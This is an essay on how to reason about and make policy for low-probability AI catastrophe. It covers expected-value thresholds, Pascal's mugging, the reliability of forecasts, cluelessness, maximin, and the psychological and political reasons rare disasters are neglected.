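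In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster growth. In their main example, AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner builds the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. This threshold is far higher than Price's 1 in 10 million, largely because Price left the benefits of AI out of his comparison.

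The 0.28% figure depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model describes how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner set it at 1.5, which they consider realistic. The planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction if risk aversion is 1, but only about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. Above 1, the total benefit people can get from consumption is limited, so no amount of wealth makes up for a sizeable chance of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner advise caution with these results because economists normally use this number to describe individuals' choices, not the survival of the species.

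They also calculated that, with risk aversion at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the whole risk, so r is 1. Being willing to pay that much for safety doesn't mean that anyone can provide it. The figures show how much is at stake, but they don't measure what another billion dollars of research would achieve.

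### An argument with very little in it

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tried to do without most of these numbers. Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, addressed people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. His argument runs as follows:

- People will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that they do so within five years.
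- Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. Even if AI advances gradually, people might lose control of their future bit by bit.
- People should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or loss of control, and a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.
- AI risk therefore calls for urgent investigation and some precautions.

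The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of catastrophe. Chappell doesn't quantify the danger itself or specify the precautions. This makes his argument hard to reject but limits what it can justify. It supports funding research, for example, but doesn't show whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion.

One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the estimate for this decade should start far below 1%. The reader also argued that progress in language models is no reason to raise that estimate, because they lack abilities that general intelligence needs. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it may be near, than in a decade picked at random. Chappell's argument is stronger. Even the expert panel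 with the longest timelines in 2026 gave AGI about a 1 in 5 chance by 2039. Superintelligence is a further step, but the large number of possible decades is not enough to justify an estimate far below 1% now.

The same reader raised two other objections, which don't depend on timing. One was that AI risk is no longer neglected, because companies, universities and governments already work on it. If they have done the easy work, the next dollar will achieve less. The other was that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. Both objections amount to claims that r is small. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment on the second. A different commenter complained that no outcome could refute a claim such as "2% within a decade", because a decade without superintelligence would be just as consistent with 0.002% or 60%. That problem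 affects every forecast in the dispute, including the low ones.

Others dispute the claim that a reasonable person can't put the chance below 1%. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* points out that the chance of 20 coins all landing heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The essay argues that probabilities in large systems are often very near zero or one, so a tiny estimate need not be overconfident. It adds that past scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

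The essay is right that a probability can be below 1%. But its figure of one in a million for 20 heads in a row assumes that the coins are fair. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has supplied two-headed coins, the chance of 20 heads is about 1 in 1,000. The essay considers a similar objection, that human reasoning can always go wrong, and rejects it on the ground that only contrary evidence should overturn strong evidence. That seems reasonable for coins, which people have tossed for centuries, but nobody has a comparable record for machines cleverer than people. Also, if the probability of an AI catastrophe tends towards zero or one, it could end up at one.

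### Pascal's mugging

If a larger possible loss always lowers the probability needed to justify preparing, anyone can justify preparing for anything by describing a large enough loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom made it into a short dialogue in 2009. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a large reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. Someone who always maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet once the reward, multiplied by the tiny chance that the mugger is telling the truth, is worth more than the wallet.

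Almost everyone thinks that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to find a rule that supports this without having implausible implications in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show this with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket gives a hundred years, and its chance of working is 99.9% of the previous ticket's. Each swap seems a good trade. After 1,000 swaps, the ticket has a 37% chance of working. After 50,000, it would give an unimaginably long life, but its chance of working is less than one in a billion trillion. The person has almost certainly lost the year of life they started with, even though each trade seemed sensible.

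Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, it is right to make the whole series of swaps. Under a timid theory, at some point a tiny extra risk is not worth taking, however large the potential gain. Under the remaining theories, every swap can be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first.

Some philosophers accept recklessness, also called fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of creating an astronomical number of good lives, and argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. For instance, people who reject it may have to let a decision about giving to charity depend on things the decision cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

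Bradley Monton took the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and proposed treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. His own cut-off was about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had suggested a much higher cut-off of 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that such men ignored.

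Ignoring very small probabilities lets Pascal refuse the mugger, but small risks add up. A short car journey carries a chance of death of very roughly 1 in 10 million. Someone who ignored every risk below 1 in a million would never wear a seat belt, although an American's lifetime risk of dying from driving is about 1 in 100. They could avoid this mistake by judging all their journeys together, but the rule gives no way to decide which risks to group. The rule is also timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because a tiny drop in probability can push a possible gain below the cut-off, where it counts for nothing.

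### Astronomical stakes

Pascal's mugging matters to the AI debate because some arguments for preventing extinction rely on the enormous number of people who could live in the future. If humanity could last for millions of years and spread through space, extinction would prevent trillions of lives or more. Even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk could then be worth more than saving many people today.

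David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the stakes are so large. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he pointed out that a high risk of extinction also shortens the future humanity can expect. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect four more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds a tenth of a century to that expectation. If the risk is only 1% in every century, humanity can expect 99 more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, again adds a tenth of a century. If all centuries are equally good, the gain is the same in both cases and far from astronomical.

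The gain from preparing becomes huge if the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. People who believe the stakes are astronomical often expect this, because they think well-designed AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Thorstad replied that the claim of a lasting fall in risk needs a strong argument of its own. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he added that calculations of the stakes often leave out the other dangers humanity would still face. They also tend to assume that future people will fill all the space available to them, though populations may well shrink.

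Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds to basing the case for preparation on future generations. A government that took that argument literally would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minute reductions in risk, such as building underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world and trained to restart civilisation. Voters would reject such policies. Their calculation therefore leaves out future generations, and they find that about 80% of the benefit to Americans would go to people already alive. Thorstad's objections to astronomical stakes don't apply to that part of the case.

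### Is preparing for AI catastrophe a Pascalian bet?

A 0.1% chance of catastrophe is too high to count as Pascalian. It is ten times Buffon's cut-off and about the same as the yearly chance of a house fire in the insurance example, and people insure against fire without needing any unusual philosophy. Bengio makes the same point about the 5% chance of extinction-level harm that the median AI researcher gave in a 2023 survey. He adds that losses can be unacceptable without being infinite, so ordinary decision theory applies.

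Critics can reply that their argument was always about the chance that one person's action prevents a catastrophe, because that is what matters when someone decides what to do, rather than the chance of the catastrophe itself. Suppose the risk is 1% and all the world's safety research together reduces it by a tenth. The research then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity. Divided equally among 10,000 researchers, that is 1 in 10 million each, which Buffon would have treated as zero.

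This reply would also count against voting, since a single vote in a large national election has a similarly small chance of deciding the result, yet few people reject voting for that reason. If all 10,000 researchers treated their own contribution as zero and quit, they would together give up a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone. Each researcher's 1 in 10 million chance of saving 8 billion people still amounts to 800 lives on average, which is a good result for one career even without counting future people.

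The comparison with voting fails if the chance of preventing a catastrophe is small because the whole safety research programme might achieve nothing. In an election, officials will certainly count the votes, and enough votes will certainly decide the result. Suppose the $10 billion programme removes only one ten-thousandth of a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The programme as a whole then has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the disaster. That would be worth $330 million counting only American lives, or $8 billion if every life on Earth were valued at the American figure. Both amounts are below the programme's cost, so only the value of future generations could justify it, which is where Thorstad's objections and the puzzles about tiny probabilities matter. If the same programme removed 1% of the risk, it would be worth $33 billion in American lives alone.

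## Can policy rest on probabilities that nobody can check?

The threshold formula gives the probability of catastrophe above which a precaution is worth taking, but somebody still has to judge whether the actual probability is above it. Estimates for AI run from 1 in 10 million to more than 1 in 10. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on any of them. They did not object to academics or companies making such forecasts, but they wanted governments to ask for the evidence behind them, as everyone would if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

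### Where a probability can come from

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, perhaps people of the same age in the same city. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, thinks that even apparently unique political events have reference classes. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 had no precedent, but it could count as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement.

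Narayanan and Kapoor replied that AI extinction is much further from anything on record. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid destroying a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide.

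AI has no theory of this kind, and forecasters often extend a historical trend instead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early example. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, turned this into a general law of acceleration for technology and thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini conclude that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how history works, a question that technical expertise can't settle.

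Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction a chance of at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave one close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and thought the forecasters were speculating much as anyone else would. One reason was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

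This criticism applies more to the chance that advanced AI would be catastrophic than to the chance that it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of test results and economic effects because people can check them.

### Two forecasters who are hard to tell apart

People trust a weather forecaster who has a good record, even if they know nothing about the method. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could justify the same trust in a forecast of extinction. One reason is that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to extinction. For example, a good record of predicting elections would not give people a reason to believe the same forecaster's prediction that aliens will land within a year.

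Another reason is that mistakes about rare events hardly change a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods. A common method is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. Someone who gives rain a 90% chance scores −0.11 if it rains and −2.3 if it stays dry.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, and the true probabilities in each set range evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. This habit would be disastrous in someone who advises on extinction, but it affects only one forecast in 100. G scores about 0.0025 points worse on those forecasts on average, or 0.000025 points worse averaged over all forecasts. Luck moves a single score by a few tenths of a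 point, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better than G. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A long tournament about rare events could therefore reveal G's error, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable. The tournament still couldn't show who was good at judging the risk of human extinction from AI, because none of its questions could be about that.

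### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among those who work on AI safety, giving a high probability of doom can be a way to show commitment. These are good reasons to be wary of surveys. But people who build AI for a living also have an incentive to think it safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss what might make estimates too low.

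Their other reason is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so unsure forecasters have an incentive to answer near the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million. The average, about 5%, has the best expected score. It is also the correct figure for a decision based on expected value, although it may look inflated because there is an even chance that the risk is negligible.

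### What a government owes the people it restricts

The essay also relies on the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company can act on a hunch, but a government that bans companies from releasing their models openly has to justify the ban to those companies and to everyone who would have used the models. Some forecasters' estimate of 3% is a weak justification if they can't explain how they reached it. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, whereas Huw Price put it on people who want to dismiss the danger. Both can be right if Price's rule applies to research and theirs applies to bans.

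But the principle doesn't clearly favour leaving AI companies alone. If the danger is real, a company that builds a superintelligent system is risking the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. Those people can reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the existential risk from AI were negligible. They opposed restrictions on AI development, which they said were likely to increase that risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. I think the reader is right. There may be a good case that restrictions would backfire, but it can't be based on the unreliability of forecasts.

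Another reader pointed out that the threshold formula lacks a baseline when applied to AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to prevent it, but AI companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Officials can still compare the world with and without a particular programme, but a general "probability of doom" doesn't give them that comparison.

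### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He concluded that society should "take the plunge", though he supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it. In an interview announced two months later in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also argued that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom to guard against an uncertain risk.

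In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander took Cowen to be arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He called this mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy and looked for a better argument in Cowen's post. He tested three candidates, mostly by imagining that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth.

- **Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so the risk is low without strong evidence to the contrary.** Nobody has a record of arriving starships, or of machines cleverer than people. Someone could point out that about a hundred major inventions have left humanity alive. Alexander could answer that in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. He called this contest "reference class tennis".
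- **There are a hundred possible futures and extinction is only one, so its chance is 1%.** The aliens might be traders, missionaries or long dead. Anyone can make the danger look smaller by inventing more harmless stories, because nothing makes the stories equally likely.
- **Without proof, the chance counts as zero.** Alexander compared this with early claims that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

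Alexander then proposed his own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, describes a well-known problem with rules like this. Suppose someone takes a book from a shelf, and nobody else knows what colours the books are. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are red, blue, yellow and so on. Alexander's rule therefore has the same fault as the second argument he rejected, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

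Alexander's defense of using numbers doesn't depend on the rule. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he pointed out that people know a lot that is relevant to AI, including that most technologies do not destroy the world. A probability sums up how that knowledge seems to balance, and it is clearer than "unlikely", which could mean 5% or 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports him on this, because they needed numbers to explain one of their own objections. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

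They also largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. The remaining dispute is over how much weight to give those probabilities. Alexander noted that a coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. The two are equivalent for a single bet, but only the second is worth testing first. A government given only the 50% figure can't tell which kind of coin it has, and so can't tell whether testing would be useful.

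### The best case for Cowen

Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, but Cowen's post contains one, about the alternatives to AI. Cowen thought the calm most Americans had known all their lives was ending anyway, so nobody could choose "ongoing stasis". A society that rejected AI would face different unknown dangers without AI's help. If the future is equally hard to predict with or without AI, that uncertainty is no reason to reject AI.

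Cowen also criticized how people reason about AI. He argued that it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated society would adapt, so people who reason about the future from scratch grow gloomier the longer they go on. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had similar doubts. He held that people learn what causes what from experience and can't work it out by reasoning alone, and he warned planners against long chains of consequences, because something is sure to upset them. On this view, nobody can know how a superintelligent machine would behave without first observing some very capable ones.

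These arguments are better than the three Alexander tested, and they are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but they don't show that going ahead with AI is wise. Cowen himself expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make. If arguing about AI made people steadily gloomier, participants in the 2022 tournament should have become gloomier over months of debate, but few changed their minds. Hume's point also applies to optimists, since nobody has experience of superintelligent machines turning out to be safe.

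Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, to whom Cowen's post alludes, offer a way to decide without probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing several actions, criticizing them, and choosing the one that best withstands the criticism. This is a sensible way to run a debate, but "it might kill everyone" can be said against almost any powerful technology, and people have to judge how likely that is before they can decide how much weight to give that criticism.

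### Cluelessness

Even a government that knew the exact risk from AI might not know whether its precautions would do more good than harm. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected more generally to judging acts by their consequences, because most of those lie in a future that nobody can foresee. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates the objection with a priest's story about a boy who saved another child, supposedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

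Small acts have large effects too. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. The delay changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and those children affect others for thousands of years. The good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out, because the total of many random gains and losses tends to grow with the square root of their number.

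Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects will not. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction between harmless and harmful cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

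Greaves argues that the problem cases are those where people have real but different reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Free bed nets save children from malaria, but they may also make the population larger or smaller, and either change could be good or bad. Similarly, slowing AI development might give safety researchers time, or it might hand the lead to less careful developers. The arguments on each side are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

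Mogensen suggests that a person in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the rule he considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value across the whole range. Suppose the estimates for a safety programme run from cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points to raising it by 0.05. Funding the programme is better at one end and worse at the other, so a government may fund it or not. A tiny change in the chance of extinction could also outweigh the lives saved by bed nets. Mogensen therefore finds that, under the same rule, a donor who only wants to do the most good need not prefer bed nets, which save a child's life for about $4,500, to granting sick children's wishes at about $7,500 each.

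If Mogensen is right, cluelessness can remove a duty to prepare, but it doesn't forbid preparing. It also removes any duty to leave AI alone. He admits that he can't prove the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough to support his conclusion, and that his argument relies largely on intuition.

The rule may also lead someone to refuse a certain gain. Suppose one bet pays $15 if AI advances quickly and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet someone whose probability for rapid progress ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet, because each has an expected loss at one end of the range. A government that judges its precautions one at a time could similarly reject a package that would help however fast AI advanced.

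### Precaution and the worst case

Some rules for avoiding disaster need no probabilities. The precautionary principle, as governments adopted it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version requires little more, but stronger ones would stop an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Maximin is a more exact rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

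The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that there are risks on every side, so a strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. The principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers. The worst outcome of going ahead with AI is that the machines kill everyone, and the worst outcome of stopping is that something else does, such as a pandemic that AI would have helped to prevent. Maximin compares only these worst outcomes, so it gives a tie. Sunstein still accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also considered its costs.

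In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin for a limited set of cases, using three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the outcome they can guarantee, and the other options must risk outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which rules out most far-fetched scenarios but still requires some judgement of likelihood.

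Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives good reason to think that AI meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities. A permanent halt to AI fails his condition about gains, because many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth that AI might bring. A halt also doesn't guarantee a safe minimum if other dangers remain. Gardiner's conditions suit a precaution much better when people give up little by taking it.

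A milder form of maximin compares options by their lowest expected value across a range of probabilities. It can recommend doing nothing. In the safety programme example, funding might raise the risk by 0.05 percentage points, while not funding leaves it unchanged, so the rule recommends not funding the programme. Mogensen objects that the rule makes people act as if their most pessimistic estimate were correct. He thinks rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

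### Deciding with a range

The case against numerical estimates is strong enough that no government should let a decision depend on whether the risk is 2% or 3%. Many decisions don't need such precision. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether policymakers believe the risk is 1% or 0.01%, and the threshold formula gives an answer for each policy. The $10 billion safety programme passes at either figure if it removes a tenth of the risk, but only at 1% if it removes a hundredth. A restriction on AI that cost $1 trillion and halved the risk would pass at 1% but fail at 0.01%, because its threshold is about 0.06%, counting only American lives.

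Wrongly imposing that restriction would lose far less than wrongly rejecting it. If the risk is 0.01%, the restriction costs $1 trillion and saves $165 billion, a net loss of $835 billion. If the risk is 1%, rejecting it forgoes a net gain of $15.5 trillion. A government would therefore need only about 5% confidence in the higher figure to justify the restriction. Nobody can check that 5% either, but a government could strongly doubt the higher figure and still be justified in acting.

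The calculation assumes that the restriction halves the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, a higher probability of catastrophe would strengthen the case against the restrictions.

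## Why do people and institutions neglect rare disasters?

People often fail to prepare even when experts agree that a danger is real. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most exposed to an eruption of Vesuvius, despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of cash to move (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*). Psychologists and economists have found habits of mind that could explain this neglect, but also others that make people exaggerate rare dangers, so each side in the AI dispute can use the research against the other.

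### The ostrich effect

The term "ostrich effect" comes from a study of Israel's financial markets. In 2006 Galai and Sade, in *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, reported that government Treasury bills had paid more than equally risky bank deposits. Deposits are harder to cash in early, so they should have paid more. Taxes, risk and trading costs didn't explain the gap, which was wider in uncertain times. Galai and Sade suggested that investors accepted lower returns on deposits because they didn't have to watch the value go up and down, in effect paying for the "bliss of ignorance". This evidence is indirect because the study compared returns and didn't observe investors avoiding information.

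Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, tested whether investors avoid bad news by counting how often they checked their accounts online. They reasoned that knowing about a loss hurts more than suspecting one, so people who hear that the market has fallen may put off looking at their own savings. In Sweden's state pension system, people checked their accounts about 9,800 times a day between 2002 and 2004, not counting visits to move money. When the market was 1% higher relative to its average over the previous four days, they checked 120 to 140 more times, an increase of just over 1%. At the American fund company Vanguard, which had about 417,000 logins a day, there were 18,000 to 23,000 more logins after the same rise, an increase of about 5%.

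Later studies gave mixed results. Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, followed 617 British clients of Barclays and found that they logged in more both after the market rose and after it fell. These were active investors who had volunteered for a survey, and 93% were men. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Attention*, studied 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts and found 9.5% fewer logins on the day after a fall. But the effect reversed after drops of more than about 3%, and many people checked their accounts during the crash of 2008.

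Sicherman and colleagues also classed 79% of investors as ostriches, but that figure covers only accounts with a statistically clear pattern, about 14% of the sample by Gherzi and colleagues' count. Across all accounts, 54% leaned towards ostrich behaviour and 43% leaned the other way.

The newest experiments suggest that people avoid thinking about bad news even when they already know it. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) emailed investors about how one of their biggest shareholdings had done, then offered them money to answer questions about it. Investors were 21% more likely to take the money if the share had gone up. In a second experiment, doubling the payment made less difference than whether the share had gained or lost.

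The ostrich effect therefore seems real on average, but it is modest and can reverse when the news is dramatic. These studies all concern people's own savings. They make it plausible that some people who have heard the warnings about AI would rather not dwell on them, but they don't show how many.

### Learning from experience and from description

People also misjudge rare events even when they aren't trying to avoid anything. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). Half the students read the odds. The other half learned them by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for real money.

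One choice was much like deciding whether to buy insurance. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

People neglect rare disasters mainly because they don't try things often enough to encounter a rare event. If an event has probability p, the chance of missing it in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 10% event therefore has a 0.9⁷, or 48%, chance of never appearing in seven tries, the typical number in the experiment. Larger samples can mislead too. In 20 tries, the event comes up twice on average, but 39% of people will see it once or never, and 32% will see it three times or more. In the experiment, 78% of the students saw the rare event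 less often than its true odds implied.

Reading about a rare event has the opposite effect. People who see "a 10% chance of losing 32" tend to choose as if the chance were higher. This may be one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent may read that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to vaccinate 3,466 children to have an even chance of seeing one of these seizures.

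Other researchers have repeated the result many times. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, though some of it remained when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability predicts. The gap is usually smaller than in the original experiment. Hertwig and Wulff give an average of 13 percentage points for events with a probability of 5% or less.

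They also use the idea to explain the calm around Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. By Laplace's rule, someone who has lived there for 20 quiet years can be more than 99.9% sure that tomorrow will be quiet too. But the same rule gives a 59% chance (30 ÷ 51) of an eruption in the next 30 years. The rule is far too crude for real volcanoes, but it shows how thousands of safe days can feel like strong evidence even though we can infer little from them about the coming decades.

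### Six biases

*The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), by Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton business school, lists six biases that lead people to prepare too little. The examples of myopia and amnesia below are Kunreuther's, from BRINK's *Which biases are impacting your decision making*. The other four examples are simple illustrations.

| Bias | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Look only a short way ahead | A company judges a safety measure by next year's balance sheet |
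| Amnesia | Forget past disasters too quickly | A household buys insurance after a flood and cancels it after a few dry years |
| Optimism | Expect losses to happen to someone else | A family by a river thinks the water will reach only the neighbours |
| Inertia | Leave things as they are when unsure | A homeowner can't choose between two kinds of storm shutter and buys neither |
| Simplification | Consider only some of the facts | A buyer dismisses a 1% yearly chance of flooding, which comes to 26% over a 30-year mortgage |
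| Herding | Copy other people | Nobody in a street evacuates because nobody else has left |

Meyer told Wharton Magazine that excessive optimism was the most fundamental of the six biases. The list is useful to someone deciding whether to buy flood insurance, because the odds and costs of floods are known well enough to show that going without is often a mistake. It is less useful for deciding whether a neglected danger is real, since at least one of the six will fit almost any failure to prepare. Some of the biases can also cause overreaction, as when herding leads shoppers to empty the shelves because everyone else is doing so.

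### Why governments prepare too little

Politicians have their own reasons to neglect rare disasters, even if they make none of these mistakes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand, yet they estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Much of that benefit might also come under a president's successor.

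The $15 is an average for past spending, so the next dollar might achieve less. It also concerns natural disasters, which happen often enough for researchers to measure what preparation saves. Nobody can produce a similar figure for AI. But the study does weaken the argument that governments would already have acted on AI if the danger were serious, because they pass up precautions worth many times their cost even against storms and floods.

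A recent disaster can make a country take the next one more seriously. South Korea handled an outbreak of the MERS virus badly in 2015, and many observers think this is why it responded so quickly to Covid-19 in 2020. Experience can also make a country complacent. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and most South Koreans learned not to worry about them.

Successful prevention can also make a danger seem exaggerated, a problem called the preparedness paradox. If a government stops an outbreak early, few people die, and the public may conclude that the disease was never dangerous. People still argue about whether the millennium bug was ever a serious threat for the same reason.

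A small calculation shows how much a quiet period should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If real, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year when nobody takes precautions. Then ten years pass without a disaster.

| Precautions in force | Chance that the danger is real, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Precautions that halve the yearly risk | 37% |
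| Precautions that remove the risk | 50% |

The better the precautions against a disaster, the less people can learn about the underlying risk from the fact that none has happened. With perfect precautions, they should remain exactly as unsure of that risk as they were at the start. The mistake in the preparedness paradox is to interpret years without a disaster as if nobody had taken precautions.

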